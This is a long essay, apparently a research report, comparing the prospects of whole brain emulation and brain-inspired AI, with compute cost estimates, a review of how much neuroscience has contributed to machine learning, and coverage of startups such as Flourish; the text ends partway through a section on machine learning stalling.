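Even with the map, the neuron models and the update rules, researchers would need a computer that could run the model. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the more detailed of their two versions of a human-scale model would need 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98% of them for synapses. Neither that figure nor their estimate of 1 to 3 petabytes of memory includes long-term learning.

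The memo starts from these numbers and converts them into Nvidia H100 chips, graphics processors (GPUs) that AI companies use widely. Each has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, can do about 67 trillion of the relevant operations a second, and can move about 3 terabytes a second to and from that memory. The table shows how many chips each limit would require for one emulation running at the speed of a human brain:

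| Limit | Updating every synapse 10,000 times a second | Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 209,000 | about 5,000 |
| Memory size | 34,000 | about 44,000, including learning |
| Memory traffic | 9 million | 12,000–36,000 |

The second method saves so much because neurons fire only about once a second on average, so nearly all the updates in the first method have no meaningful effect. Memory size then becomes the main limit. Simulating learning requires storing more information for every synapse, which raises the total to about 5 petabytes. Storing the numbers less precisely brings it back down to about 3.5 petabytes.

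The memo's range of 10,000–40,000 GPUs is optimistic. Its lower figures assume that builders can delete many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain model. Deleting them would also break the requirement that an emulation follow an accurate connectome. The upper figure rises to about 56,000 if the numbers that track learning need full precision, which the memo's appendix acknowledges is possible. On the appendix's own assumptions, memory traffic needs nearly as many GPUs as memory does, although the appendix says traffic would no longer matter. If neurons fired three times a second, the traffic would need 36,000 to 109,000 GPUs. In recordings, human neurons at rest average between 0.5 and 4 spikes a second.

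Fudan's run is another reason for caution. It used 14,012 older GPUs to simulate simple neurons with far fewer synapses and no long-term learning, yet it ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Matching real time would have taken at least 900,000 of the same chips, even if adding chips caused no delays. Today's chips are much faster, but the memo's figures also depend on software that passes signals between chips far more efficiently than anyone has shown at this scale.

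Newer chips have more memory, up to 288 gigabytes among those Zanichelli and colleagues mention. About 12,000 chips with that much memory could hold 3.5 petabytes, though each would have to handle more traffic.

At $2 an hour for each H100, the memo's range comes to $20,000–80,000 an hour, and 56,000 chips would cost $112,000 an hour. The memo's central estimate, $40,000 an hour for 20,000 chips, is 200 times the $200 an hour it assumes for a senior professional. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. The emulation also couldn't make up for its price by thinking much faster, because all the chips have to finish each step, a ten-thousandth of a second of brain time, before any can start the next. The memo estimates that this limits an emulation to about five times human speed. Hanson's ems typically run a thousand times faster than people. At that speed, each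 step would have to finish in a ten-millionth of a second, less time than a signal takes to cross the network and return.

These prices would rule out an em workforce in the next few years, but they may not matter for an emulation that arrives in the late 2040s. If computing costs fall tenfold every five years, roughly the pace behind the 2008 roadmap's forecasts, an hour that costs $40,000 now would cost about $2 in 2048. Memory may get cheaper more slowly than arithmetic. If costs fell half as fast, the hour would cost about $250 in 2048, close to the price of the professional.

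## The argument that partial brain knowledge yields AI before a full emulation

An emulation needs a wiring map, neuron models, update rules and a very large computer, and researchers won't get all of these at once. Some people expect brain research to produce human-level AI before it produces an emulation, because AI developers could use the early results while emulation teams were still working on the rest. This argument could apply even if today's machine learning fails. Emulation is most likely to come first if machine learning stalls for decades, but a stall would also give AI developers a strong reason to study the brain for whatever their models lacked.

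### Bostrom's version

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI was "fairly likely" to arrive first even if emulation research went quickly. His reason, quoted in the reading notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, was the possibility of "neuromorphic AIs based on partial emulations".

Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, suggested that programmers might need only the brain's basic computational principles, since a full understanding of the brain was very far off. They already knew some of these principles, such as that the brain is a network, learns from reward and processes perceptions in a hierarchy. There might be only a few more to find, and somebody could then combine them in a program that ignored most of the biology. He expected emulation research to lead to AI of this kind well before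 it produced an emulation. A crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind would come next, and one good enough to preserve a particular person's beliefs and personality would come later.

The forecast affected his advice. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of a later chapter, he thought promoting emulation made more sense for people who expected it to arrive at about the same time as AI, or who worried less about brain-inspired AI.

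Bostrom was guessing, and he wrote that nobody knew which path would succeed first. He also wrote that emulation would need very sophisticated technology but no new theoretical breakthrough. If emulation teams can copy a brain without learning the principles it works by, it isn't obvious how their work would teach those principles to AI developers.

### Why usable parts come early

People who oppose emulation research on safety grounds have since developed the argument in more detail, starting from the fact that some parts of the brain are much easier to copy than others. Microscopes can follow single neurons near the surface of a mouse's brain but not deep inside it. An experimenter can record thousands of electrical signals in an afternoon because each lasts milliseconds, while changes in which genes a neuron uses can take hours or days. The cortex has a fairly similar layout throughout,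 so a discovery about one patch probably applies to others. The hypothalamus, a deep region that controls drives such as hunger, consists of many small groups of cells with different jobs, which researchers have to study more or less one at a time. Extra money would speed up all this work, but the hard parts would still take years longer than the easy ones.

Researchers would therefore have many partial brain emulations before they had a whole one. A partial emulation needn't talk or think. A model that stayed accurate for one neuron over several days would count and, for this argument, so would the methods for building it. One opponent thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would help AI without producing an emulation. A project could in theory avoid this by spending nearly all its time on a scanner and then getting all its data at once, but brain-mapping teams have published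 their results as they went, first from a worm, then from a fly and a cubic millimetre of mouse brain.

AI developers are also better placed than neuroscientists to use the parts. They have far more money, computing power and engineers, and they don't need a part to fit with the rest of a brain, so a better learning rule is useful to them as soon as it improves a model. The opponents compare this with AI safety research, where ideas meant to make AI safer have also helped developers make it more capable. Some groups, including the company Flourish, are already looking for such parts. Even Schons, who wants emulation to succeed, sees brain models partly as a way to discover nature's solutions to computing problems and use them elsewhere.

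Defenders of emulation sometimes suggest a single large, secret project that goes all the way to a human emulation, so that nobody else gets the parts. But the project would have the parts before the whole, so its managers would have to refuse, for years, to build AI with them. Secrecy would also be hard to keep, because the project would need tens of billions of dollars even on Schons's optimistic budget, experts from many fields and probably decades of work. Staff would leave and take their knowledge with them, and even the news that a technique worked would help others reproduce it.

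How much emulation researchers would have to hide from AI developers depends on which technology matures last. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom made the related point that the order in which scanning, hardware and modelling mature affects how much warning people would get before emulations arrive. If good neuron models came early and scanning came last, AI developers would have had the models for years. If the scans came early and the models last, they would have had mostly maps, which may be much less use to them.

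An emulation, unlike an AI, can't work with only some of the brain's parts. It might still work without a few types of cell, but many other omissions would cripple it. A copy that kept ordinary human values would have to meet an even higher standard, because a mind could lose its capacity for compassion and still solve problems well.

This premise is plausible but imprecise. An expert quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute says scientists have no consensus on what a "good enough" emulation would be. People survive strokes that destroy many millions of neurons, so a mind can tolerate losing a lot of tissue, but probably not a mechanism that operates throughout the brain, such as the ability of synapses to change.

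Some people hope to model only the brain's fast electrical activity, on the grounds that slow molecular signals contribute little to thinking in large brains. A team that did this would not work out the learning mechanisms that AI developers might want. But with fixed synapses, the model would behave like a person only briefly. One opponent expects a model that does so for one minute to be about as useful as a current language model. A few people have suggested linking many short-lived copies, each of which would do half a minute's work and pass on its results. Nobody has shown that this could add up to a month of professional work, and AI agents already keep notes for themselves in much the same way. An electrical model would therefore be another partial emulation, and probably not a very useful one.

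### Learning the algorithm or training on the data

Brain research could help AI in two ways. Scientists could work out the brain's learning algorithm, the procedure by which it turns experience into skills, and developers could write it as a program. Alternatively, developers could train a network on brain data without anyone working out the algorithm.

Using the brain's algorithms in AI requires understanding them. According to an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, understanding a brain region well enough to simulate it takes observations that narrow the possibilities, an idea of what the region is for, an idea of how an algorithm could do that job, and a lot of work to fit these together. The resulting program could be far simpler than a brain. Developers could leave out everything that neurons do to stay alive and everything that the brain's owner learned, then train the program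 on new data. An emulation team would need to know exactly how the brain's biology carries out the same algorithms, for perhaps a thousand types of neuron, and would also need the contents of one person's memory.

If emulation teams needed as little understanding of the brain as the 2008 roadmap claimed, their work might not lead to AI before a full emulation. A team could in principle scan every atom in a brain and run the result without learning anything about how it thinks, but this would take far too much computing power. The safety researcher says that simulating a chip transistor by transistor is so slow that today's fastest computer couldn't run Pong, a video game from 1972, in real time. Teams therefore have to simplify, and to do that they need to know which details matter.

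The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a human-scale network of simple spiking neurons might run on tens of thousands of today's chips. But using such simple neurons assumes that the details they leave out don't matter. Researchers would have to test that assumption on small pieces of brain first, and they will be able to copy a patch of cortex before they can copy a whole brain.

It isn't clear how much a copied patch of brain would help AI. Opponents of emulation worry that a developer could take an emulated mouse cortex, enlarge it many times and train it. A defender of emulation replied that engineers can inspect every number inside a language model and still don't understand how it thinks, so a copied brain needn't reveal its algorithm either. That seems right for a copy with fixed synapses. But developers know how they trained the language model, and a brain copy that could still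 learn would include the equivalent of that training procedure, which they could use without understanding it.

Copying part of a brain might not be worth the price. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work, even after distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). If that also holds for parts of brains, a copied part would be valuable mainly as something to study.

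The data channel includes what one proponent calls brain imitation learning, which means training a network to reproduce a brain's activity and connections. Pretraining on text gives language models general knowledge that makes later training much easier, and training on brain data might give a network a similar head start. Artificial networks that process images already develop activity somewhat like that of the visual cortex, and researchers have used recordings of brain activity to reconstruct the pictures that people were looking at. The proponent also doubts that people would collect decades of expensive brain data between the first insect emulation and the first human one without training AI on it.

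One objection is that evolution fitted the brain's architecture to its neurons, so copying that architecture might not help a network of very different artificial units unless developers also had good neuron models. The person who raised it accepted that developers could avoid the problem by imitating the brain's activity instead.

The shortage of data is a bigger obstacle. Text records what people think and is easy to collect in enormous quantities. Recordings of single neurons in people are short and cover almost none of the brain. Mouse recordings are much richer, but mice can't perform human tasks such as accounting. Brain data would give AI a large advantage only if they contained something useful that text and video lack, such as unwritten steps in a person's reasoning. Some people expect ultrasound or other non-invasive methods to supply such data in bulk, but for now these methods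 combine the signals of many neurons.

### How filling the gaps turns a copy into an AI

Emulation teams will also use machine learning, because they can't measure everything. Jain and Lichtman (2026), who work on brain mapping, expect AI to drive much of their field's further progress, partly by enabling predictive models of neural circuits.

Suppose a team had a complete map of a person's brain and good electrical models but no update rules. It could put in an artificial learning rule and adjust it until the model learned new tasks as well as a person does. Many different rules would achieve this, so the team would probably end up with one that differs from the brain's. The model would then drift away from the original person, like any emulation with slightly wrong update rules.

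Each improvement of this kind would make the model more capable without making it much more like the person. The team could instead train it to imitate records of the person's behaviour, but a program can imitate people's words fairly well without working as a brain does, as language models do. The team would then have made something useful by taking some parts from a brain and training the rest. An AI developer could do the same without needing the result to resemble anyone.

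Training doesn't always make a model less biologically realistic. Training the model of the fly's visual system made its simulated neurons behave more like real ones, probably because the wiring map left few other ways to do the task. How far training moves a model from biology therefore depends on how tightly measurements constrain the model, and so far they constrain models of learning in the human cortex very little.

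### Whether mapping can stay separate from understanding

The safety researcher accepts much of the case against emulation projects but thinks it is too sweeping. He separates the brain regions that mainly learn, such as the cortex, from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply innate drives such as hunger, fear of pain and concern for other people. He thinks human intelligence comes mainly from a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that whoever works it out will build superhuman AI soon afterwards.

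He doesn't expect wiring maps to help much with that. A map of the cortex mostly records what an animal has learned, much as a language model's parameters result from its training but don't show how the training worked. Neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so a map would add little. He expects a map to be more useful for the hypothalamus and brainstem. By his count, they contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and scientists characterise about ten more each year. At that pace, characterising them all would take centuries, and a map would at least show scientists which groups to study first.

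In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne make a similar case to policymakers. They point out that existing maps of brain fragments omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour, and that these structures could hold clues about how to design an AI's rewards.

In 2017, Eth urged researchers to develop nanoscale probes because he thought they would help emulation more than brain-inspired AI. But he also expected the probes to reveal how neural circuits work, which is the kind of knowledge that brain-inspired AI needs.

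The leading opponent is weakly inclined to think that mapping might be harmless, but he worries that a published map would make partial emulations easier to build. His main answer is that a map alone isn't an emulation. Any project that ended with a working human emulation would have been able to copy powerful parts earlier, whichever kind of research supplied them. The safety researcher agrees with that, but the two still disagree about whether to fund mapping, because the opponent doubts that funders can tell in advance which research will be harmless.

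Their agreement matters more for the order of arrival, since both expect an emulation project to make human-level AI possible before it finishes. Separate mapping could still shorten AI's lead. If somebody had a complete map of the human brain before anyone understood its learning algorithm, emulation teams and AI developers would both be waiting for someone to discover that algorithm. The researcher thinks the two might then arrive at nearly the same time, and that emulation could even arrive a year or two earlier if its team kept the discovery secret and was lucky.

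Emulation could also lag for years after the discovery. An efficient program might store memories in a different form from the brain's, so the team would have to translate a person's memories and might lose some of them. An AI developer could substitute artificial components for whatever researchers didn't yet understand, but a team making a faithful copy couldn't. The map might lack essential information, such as which genes each neuron was using. An adult brain is used to controlling a particular body, and an emulation would have to adapt to a different one.

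### Whether an early part would be enough

Some useful partial knowledge of the brain will almost certainly arrive before a full emulation, but it may not be enough for human-level AI. An accurate neuron model, for example, might help people develop epilepsy drugs without contributing anything to AI.

Suppose that E is the set of discoveries that an emulation needs, S is the set of brain discoveries that would take AI to human level, and tᵢ is the date of discovery i. Leaving out the time needed to build each system,

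T(emulation) = the latest tᵢ in E

T(AI) = the latest tᵢ in S

If every discovery that AI needs is also needed for emulation, AI can't come later than emulation. It comes earlier only if AI can do without the last discovery that emulation needs. If AI needs something that emulation doesn't, such as a theory, AI could come later.

A hypothetical example shows how much the size of S matters. Suppose an emulation needs ten independent discoveries, each with a constant chance of happening in any year and an average wait of 20 years. All ten together then take about 59 years on average.

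| Discoveries that AI needs, out of the ten | Average wait for AI (years) | Average lead over emulation (years) | Chance that both wait for the same last discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 39 | 10% |
| 3 | 37 | 22 | 30% |
| 5 | 46 | 13 | 50% |
| 8 | 54 | 4 | 80% |

The argument is strong if AI needs only one or two things from the brain, but it weakens if AI needs most of them or if the discoveries it needs are unusually hard. There is a serious possibility that they are hard, because learning depends on the update rules, which are especially difficult to measure. But AI developers need only the general principle of how the brain learns, which scientists may well find long before they know the exact rules for every type of neuron.

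To close the gap, proponents would have to name an ability that machine learning lacks and identify the brain mechanism that provides it. They would also have to show that the mechanism works outside a brain. A convincing test would be to add it to a model that had stopped improving and see whether progress resumed with the same computing power. Finally, they would need reason to expect researchers to find the mechanism well before the rest of what an emulation requires. The theory of a uniform cortical algorithm would meet the first condition if true, but nobody has yet extracted such an algorithm and run it.

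If machine learning stalled, the value of brain research would depend on the cause. If AI lacked something that brains have, brain research would be an obvious place to look for it. If developers ran out of money or electricity, a discovery about the brain would help only if it made AI much cheaper to train or run. The brain uses only about 20 watts, so such savings may be possible. But some of that efficiency probably comes from the physical properties of its cells, which software can't copy.

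## How much neuroscience has contributed to AI so far

The argument that partial brain knowledge will lead to human-level AI assumes that AI developers can use what neuroscientists discover. They have had about 80 years to do so. Gershman (2024) reviewed that history in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* and concluded that the brain gave AI researchers loose inspiration, while ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. This differs from the usual account, in which AI developers have repeatedly used neuroscientists' discoveries. For example, the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) describes the brain's architecture as an inspiration for machine learning from its earliest networks onwards.

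Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, makes the fullest case for borrowing from neuroscience in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), written with Kumaran and colleagues. They argue that the brain is worth studying because it is the only proof that human-level intelligence is possible. Gershman discusses many of the same examples. For each example, it matters whether a discovery about brains led to the advance in AI or somebody noticed the likeness later.

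### Artificial neurons

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts started from the fact that a neuron either fires or doesn't, and argued that networks of such cells could compute logical functions. In the form that later researchers used, an artificial neuron adds up its inputs and switches on if the total is high enough:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, otherwise 0

Each x is an input, each w is the strength of that input's connection, and θ is the threshold. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt proposed a way for networks of these units to learn by adjusting the connection strengths whenever a supervisor marks an answer wrong.

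Artificial neural networks are the clearest case of knowledge about brains causing an advance in AI. Large models still store what they have learned in the strengths of connections, as neuroscientists think brains do. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 paper on networks of neurons also influenced computing more widely. According to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, it was the only work John von Neumann cited in his 49-page outline of the modern computer.

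The borrowed idea was very crude, though. The historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that McCulloch and Pitts's framework was "complete rubbish" as a description of how nervous systems are wired. Networks with several layers also needed backpropagation, an algorithm from mathematics that passes the error backwards through the layers to work out how much each connection contributed to it. Hassabis and colleagues credit neuroscientists and cognitive scientists with being the first to appreciate what backpropagation meant for intelligence, but this was good judgement about an algorithm rather than a discovery about the brain.

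### Convolutional networks

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that single cells in the visual cortex respond to light in one small part of the visual field. They also found cells that seem to combine the signals of several simpler ones. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this layered arrangement in an artificial network in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. Such networks, now called convolutional networks, dominated image recognition in the 2010s.

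Brain research also came before convolutional networks and supplied their layout. But Gershman points out that the engineers made an assumption that the research contradicted. In a convolutional network, many units apply the same connection strengths to different patches of the image. This sharing made the networks practical to train. If 10,000 units each take input from 25 pixels, the network has to learn only 25 strengths instead of 250,000. The cells that Hubel and Wiesel recorded, however, differed from one another. The patches they responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across, some had lopsided layouts, and most of the cells tested with both eyes responded to only one.

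### Learning from prediction errors

Reinforcement learning has to deal with rewards that arrive long after the actions that earned them. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988, deals with the delay by comparing one prediction with the next:

δ = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)

V is the total reward the program expects from a situation, r is the reward it has just received, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The program raises its estimate for the earlier situation if the prediction error δ is positive and lowers it if δ is negative. Similarly, a chess player who sees that her position has collapsed thinks less of her previous move without waiting to lose the game.

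Hassabis and colleagues trace this method to experiments on animals. If a dog has learned that a bell means food, and a light then starts to come on before the bell, the dog will learn to respond to the light, even if no food follows during this second stage. A change in the dog's predictions can explain this learning, even though food can't.

Gershman accepts that animal learning inspired Sutton, but thinks the influence was weak. Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto published papers on animal learning in 1981 and 1990 that relied on largely the same experiments, but only the later paper used temporal-difference learning. In between, they had worked out the structure of the engineering problem. The evidence from the brain came in 1997, when Wolfram Schultz and colleagues reported that neurons releasing dopamine behave as if they signal a prediction error. Neuroscientists could make sense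 of these recordings with an idea they had already got from engineers.

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Hassabis and colleagues count psychology as part of neuroscience, which is reasonable in a history of ideas. But temporal-difference learning drew on studies of animal conditioning, which don't require scanning or recording a brain, so it is a poor precedent for the claim that AI developers will benefit from partial brain emulations.

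### Experience replay

In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen pixels. It stored its past experiences and trained on them again later, in random order. If it had trained on them in the order they occurred, it would have learned from long runs of nearly identical moments, which makes training unstable.

Hassabis and colleagues write that theories of memory "directly inspired" experience replay. On one prominent theory, the hippocampus records events quickly and then replays them during sleep or rest, so that the cortex can absorb them slowly. However, the 2026 memo on whether emulations could make advanced AI safer dates experience replay to 1992, before both the theory paper that Hassabis and colleagues cite (1995) and the earliest recordings of replay that they cite (1996). The theory may well have encouraged DeepMind's researchers,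 several of whom were neuroscientists, to use the technique, but the technique probably didn't come from the theory.

According to the review, researchers proposed the theory to solve a known problem with artificial neural networks, which tend to forget an old task when they learn a new one. If the theory did influence DQN, the idea went from AI to neuroscience and back.

### Attention

Some image-recognition networks of the early 2010s borrowed from research on vision. Primates don't process everything they see equally. Their attention moves from place to place, and these networks copied this by taking a series of glimpses at a picture. One of them could ignore irrelevant objects in a cluttered scene, and the computation it needed grew less steeply with the size of the image.

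The attention in today's language models is a different operation. It comes from the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017. For every pair of words i and j, the model calculates how much word i should draw on word j:

a(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the model computes for words i and j. Their dot product is a single score, and dividing by the sum over all words m makes the weights add up to 1. The model then mixes information from all the words in proportion to these weights.

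Brain research's main contribution to language models was the name "attention." According to The Transmitter, the transformer's attention mechanism has little to do with what cognitive neuroscientists call attention, which depends on a person's expectations and intentions. The mechanism would also be awkward for neurons to carry out, because it multiplies two sets of activity together instead of multiplying activity by fixed connection strengths. The transformer replaced recurrent networks, which are more like the brain because their activity loops back on itself. A transformer has no loops and no internal way to track time, so on its own it can't follow an instruction to wait ten seconds before answering.

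### What Hassabis and Gershman disagree about

Hassabis and colleagues say neuroscience can help AI by inspiring new algorithms and by showing that an existing algorithm is on the right track. Gershman disagrees with them about the first benefit but accepts the second. If engineers invent a method and neuroscientists then find the brain using it, as with dopamine, he regards that as a good clue that the method matters for human-like intelligence.

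Neuroscience's contribution is hard to measure because it is easy to claim inspiration afterwards. Dropout, for example, switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Hassabis and colleagues trace it to the randomness with which neurons fire, and The Transmitter to synapses that fail to transmit. The memo's appendix lists it as owing nothing meaningful to neuroscience. Since people can trace dropout to two different biological facts, its inventors probably didn't need either.

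The best recent example supporting Hassabis's view is elastic weight consolidation, which his company published in 2017. Neuroscientists had already found that learning enlarges certain synapses, sometimes for months, and that animals forget the task if experimenters reverse the enlargement. The algorithm similarly protects old skills by slowing changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. But it hasn't become a standard part of training large language models, so it is weak evidence that borrowing from neuroscience advances AI.

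Gershman also gives a reason to expect the pattern to continue. Scientists can't derive principles from measurements alone, because they first have to know what kind of structure to look for. Many of the ideas they use came from other fields, such as information theory from communications engineering and models of memory from statistical physics. If he is right, better recordings won't produce new algorithms on their own. This objection is weaker for training a network directly on brain recordings, which needs much less theory, but nobody has shown that doing so produces better AI.

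In 2017 Hassabis and colleagues expected neuroscience to become "increasingly indispensable" to AI and listed gaps where it might help, including learning from a few examples, transferring skills and planning. AI has since improved a great deal in these areas, mostly through training transformers on more data and with more reinforcement learning. This is some of the best evidence against the forecast.

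### Whether too little was known

Defenders of brain research can reply that little has transferred to AI because, until recently, scientists knew little about the brain. Hassabis made a version of this point in *Nature* in 2012, writing that AI researchers had mostly ignored the brain as a source of algorithms and that scientists finally had tools for looking inside it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, also writing in *Nature* that year, opposed modelling machines on brains. He thought that modelling brains and computers on each other had led both fields into a dead end.

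The timing of AI's borrowings from neuroscience counts against the reply that ignorance of the brain was the main obstacle. The two strongest cases drew on work from 1943 and 1959, and later ones have been weaker even though scientists now know far more about the brain.

Another possible explanation is the difference in hardware. In the same *Nature* collection, the computer scientist Amnon Shashua pointed out that signals travel five or six orders of magnitude more slowly in the brain than in a modern processor. The brain compensates with many layers working in parallel, while a computer can search by brute force and store practically unlimited data. Some of the brain's methods may therefore solve problems that computers don't have. Even so, Shashua thought that AI would improve "in leaps and bounds" if scientists understood how the brain carries out cognitive tasks.

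A narrower version of the reply is harder to dismiss. Scientists still don't know the rules by which the cortex learns, and AI developers would want this knowledge most. The history of borrowing simpler facts is weak evidence of what these rules would be worth. The record may also miss some influence, since ideas travel with people as well as through publications. Two commentaries listed on The Transmitter's *Artificial intelligence* page dispute the use of citation counts to show that neuroscience matters little, one of them because the counts may underestimate its influence. Sussillo, who wrote *Neuroscience gave AI its start* (2026), is an example of how people carry ideas between the fields, as a computational neuroscientist who has worked for almost two decades at Google and Meta alongside a post at Stanford.

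### How much an emulation project would speed up AI

The 2026 memo turns this history into a number. Its appendix asks how much sooner human-level AI would arrive if somebody spent $100 million on emulation research first:

time saved, in years = F × S / R

F is neuroscience's share of AI progress, S is the cost of the project, and R is yearly spending on neuroscience that could be relevant to AI. The memo's central values are 3% for F and 7% for S/R, which implies that R is about $1.4 billion. Multiplying F by S/R gives 0.0021 years, or about 18 hours.

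The appendix labels the result as time saved per year of waiting for AI, but its reasoning gives the total time saved. If AI is ten years away, the project makes up 0.7% of the relevant spending over that time and speeds up AI by 0.021%, which saves 18 hours in total. If AI is 20 years away, the project's share is half as large but the speedup applies for twice as long, so the total is still 18 hours. Saving 18 hours a year would require spending $100 million every year.

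| Assumptions | Neuroscience's share of AI progress | Project's share of a year's relevant neuroscience | Time saved (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo's low case | 1% | 5% | 0.2 |
| Memo's central case | 3% | 7% | 0.8 |
| Relevant neuroscience at only $0.5 billion a year | 3% | 20% | 2.2 |
| One missing insight (described below) | 10% | 7% | 2.6 |
| Memo's high case | 10% | 10% | 3.7 |

None of these changes the conclusion for a $100 million project, but a full human emulation would cost far more. For $30 billion, which is within Schons's optimistic budget range, the central case gives seven to eight months. The formula probably isn't reliable at that scale, but it does show that "less than a day" is the estimate for a small grant, not for all the work needed to reach an emulation.

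The 3% is the weakest number. The memo bases it partly on sorting 20 major advances in machine learning by how much neuroscience contributed to them. It counts a strong contribution to two (neural networks and convolutional networks), a weak one to five and none to 13. From this it estimates neuroscience's contribution at about 20% over the whole history of machine learning, about 5% over the past 15 years and close to nothing over the past five. This method counts the invention of neural networks as one advance among 20, although most of the other 19 couldn't exist without it. It also depends on judgements about what counts as a contribution, and Hassabis and colleagues would judge several cases differently.

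The 3% estimate also rests on the gap in spending, since neuroscience that deals with computation gets only around 2% as much money as AI research and development. If neuroscience contributed much more than that, AI companies would be making a very expensive mistake by not funding it. But a company has little reason to pay for basic research that would take decades and that its competitors could read, so low spending doesn't show that the research has low value. The author thinks zero is the most likely figure, and the 3% is an average that allows for the chance that he is wrong.

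The memo also considers a second model, in which AI lacks something fundamental that the brain has, and neuroscience is the quickest or only way to find it. If such a discovery has a 20% chance per decade and would save five years, the expected saving is one year per decade, or 10%, which the author calls generous. An average may be the wrong measure in this case, because neuroscience would contribute nothing in most futures and a great deal in a few.

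This second model matters more for whether AI or brain emulation arrives first. If the 20% chance held steady, the discovery would have a 36% chance of happening within two decades, about when Schons expects the first human emulation, and a 56% chance by 2064, Sandberg's median date. There would then be a serious chance that brain research speeds up AI well before it produces an emulation. But the discovery could save five years without supplying whatever AI needs to reach human level.

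This weak record is therefore evidence against the view that brain research will produce human-level AI, because neuroscience would have to contribute much more than it has in the past 30 years. It doesn't weaken the case that machine learning will get there on its own, since machine learning made most of its recent progress with little help from neuroscience and doesn't need that help to continue.

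### Flourish and other companies betting on the brain

Some investors are betting that neuroscience will contribute more to AI in the future. Flourish, a startup founded in 2025, has raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), citing Wired. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos provided about a fifth of the money. Flourish's founders are Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist whose previous company, CTRL-labs, made technology that Meta now uses in a wristband for controlling smart glasses.

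Flourish plans to run its own neuroscience laboratory, with electron microscopes, and to study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that may be a basic unit of processing in the cortex. It hopes to find what its founders call the brain's "core algorithm", and it reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it wants to put a model on consumer devices that can learn continuously, which today's language models mostly can't do. This would be a useful advance if it worked.

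The main selling point of brain-inspired AI is energy efficiency. Flourish says a server graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information, and is aiming for a system that runs on 20 to 50 watts. Gershman is sceptical about borrowing from the brain in general, but thinks energy use is one area where it may be a helpful guide. Engineers have already built chips with spiking artificial neurons that use much less power. But other companies are looking for more efficient designs without studying brains. Cartesia, for example, uses mathematics first developed for navigation in space.

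Flourish had not shown a working system that matched its ambitions when Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) covered the funding in June, and it doesn't appear to have announced one since. The brain also may not have a single core algorithm. The size of the investment is only weak evidence that it does, because a 5% chance of success is enough to justify the valuation if success would make the company worth $50 billion. The $500 million is also about six hours of this year's capital spending at the four largest technology companies.

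Companies that drew on neuroscience to build AI have a mixed record. DeepMind began with the idea that understanding the brain and building intelligent machines were a single project, and it became one of the most successful AI laboratories. But its current language models use transformers, as those of other leading laboratories do. Numenta and Vicarious also looked to the brain for principles, and neither produced a leading AI model. Intel and IBM have worked on brain-like chips for years without displacing graphics processors.

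Investors are also funding work in the other direction, which uses AI to understand the brain. Hemispheric, another NeuroAI company, has raised $52 million for Descartes, a six-billion-parameter model that reads brain activity from outside the skull (Dina (2026), in *A Face ID pioneer's NeuroAI startup raises $52M*). Gershman thinks ideas have usually moved in this direction, from AI to neuroscience.

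Flourish could provide much better evidence than the historical examples, because it is looking for new findings about the brain to use in AI. It would have to show that a mechanism its laboratory found in real neurons helps a model learn or save energy, and that the advantage disappears when engineers remove the mechanism.

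## How emulation could still come first

Emulation could still come first if AI were held back for long enough or emulation sped up a great deal. The best case for this combines several fairly believable events. Developers have kept AI improving partly by multiplying their spending, which they can't do for much longer, so progress might slow around 2030 with AI still short of human level. A serious accident might then persuade governments to forbid more powerful models. Emulation researchers would know their goal is possible, since every human brain is a working example, and would have a rough list of the steps to reach it. They could use existing AI to trace neurons and analyse data, and they might attract some of the money and engineers that AI companies no longer needed.

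Emulation could come first on some forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects a demanding form of human-level AI in 2050 if it arrives this century, while Schons thinks a human emulation could be ready by the late 2040s. But for emulation to come first, AI would have to stay below human level for about 20 more years on Schons's optimistic schedule, or about 37 on Sandberg's median date. Few of the events that might delay AI would last that long.

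### If machine learning stalls

The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who co-founded the Carboncopies Foundation to promote brain emulation, recommends emulation research as a hedge against a stall in AI progress. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) builds on an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who measured AI progress in tenfold increases in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. He estimated that developers would gain about five of these increases in four years and about ten over the 2020s. Moore's law, the long trend of improvement in ordinary chips, delivered only 1 to 1.5 per decade at its best.

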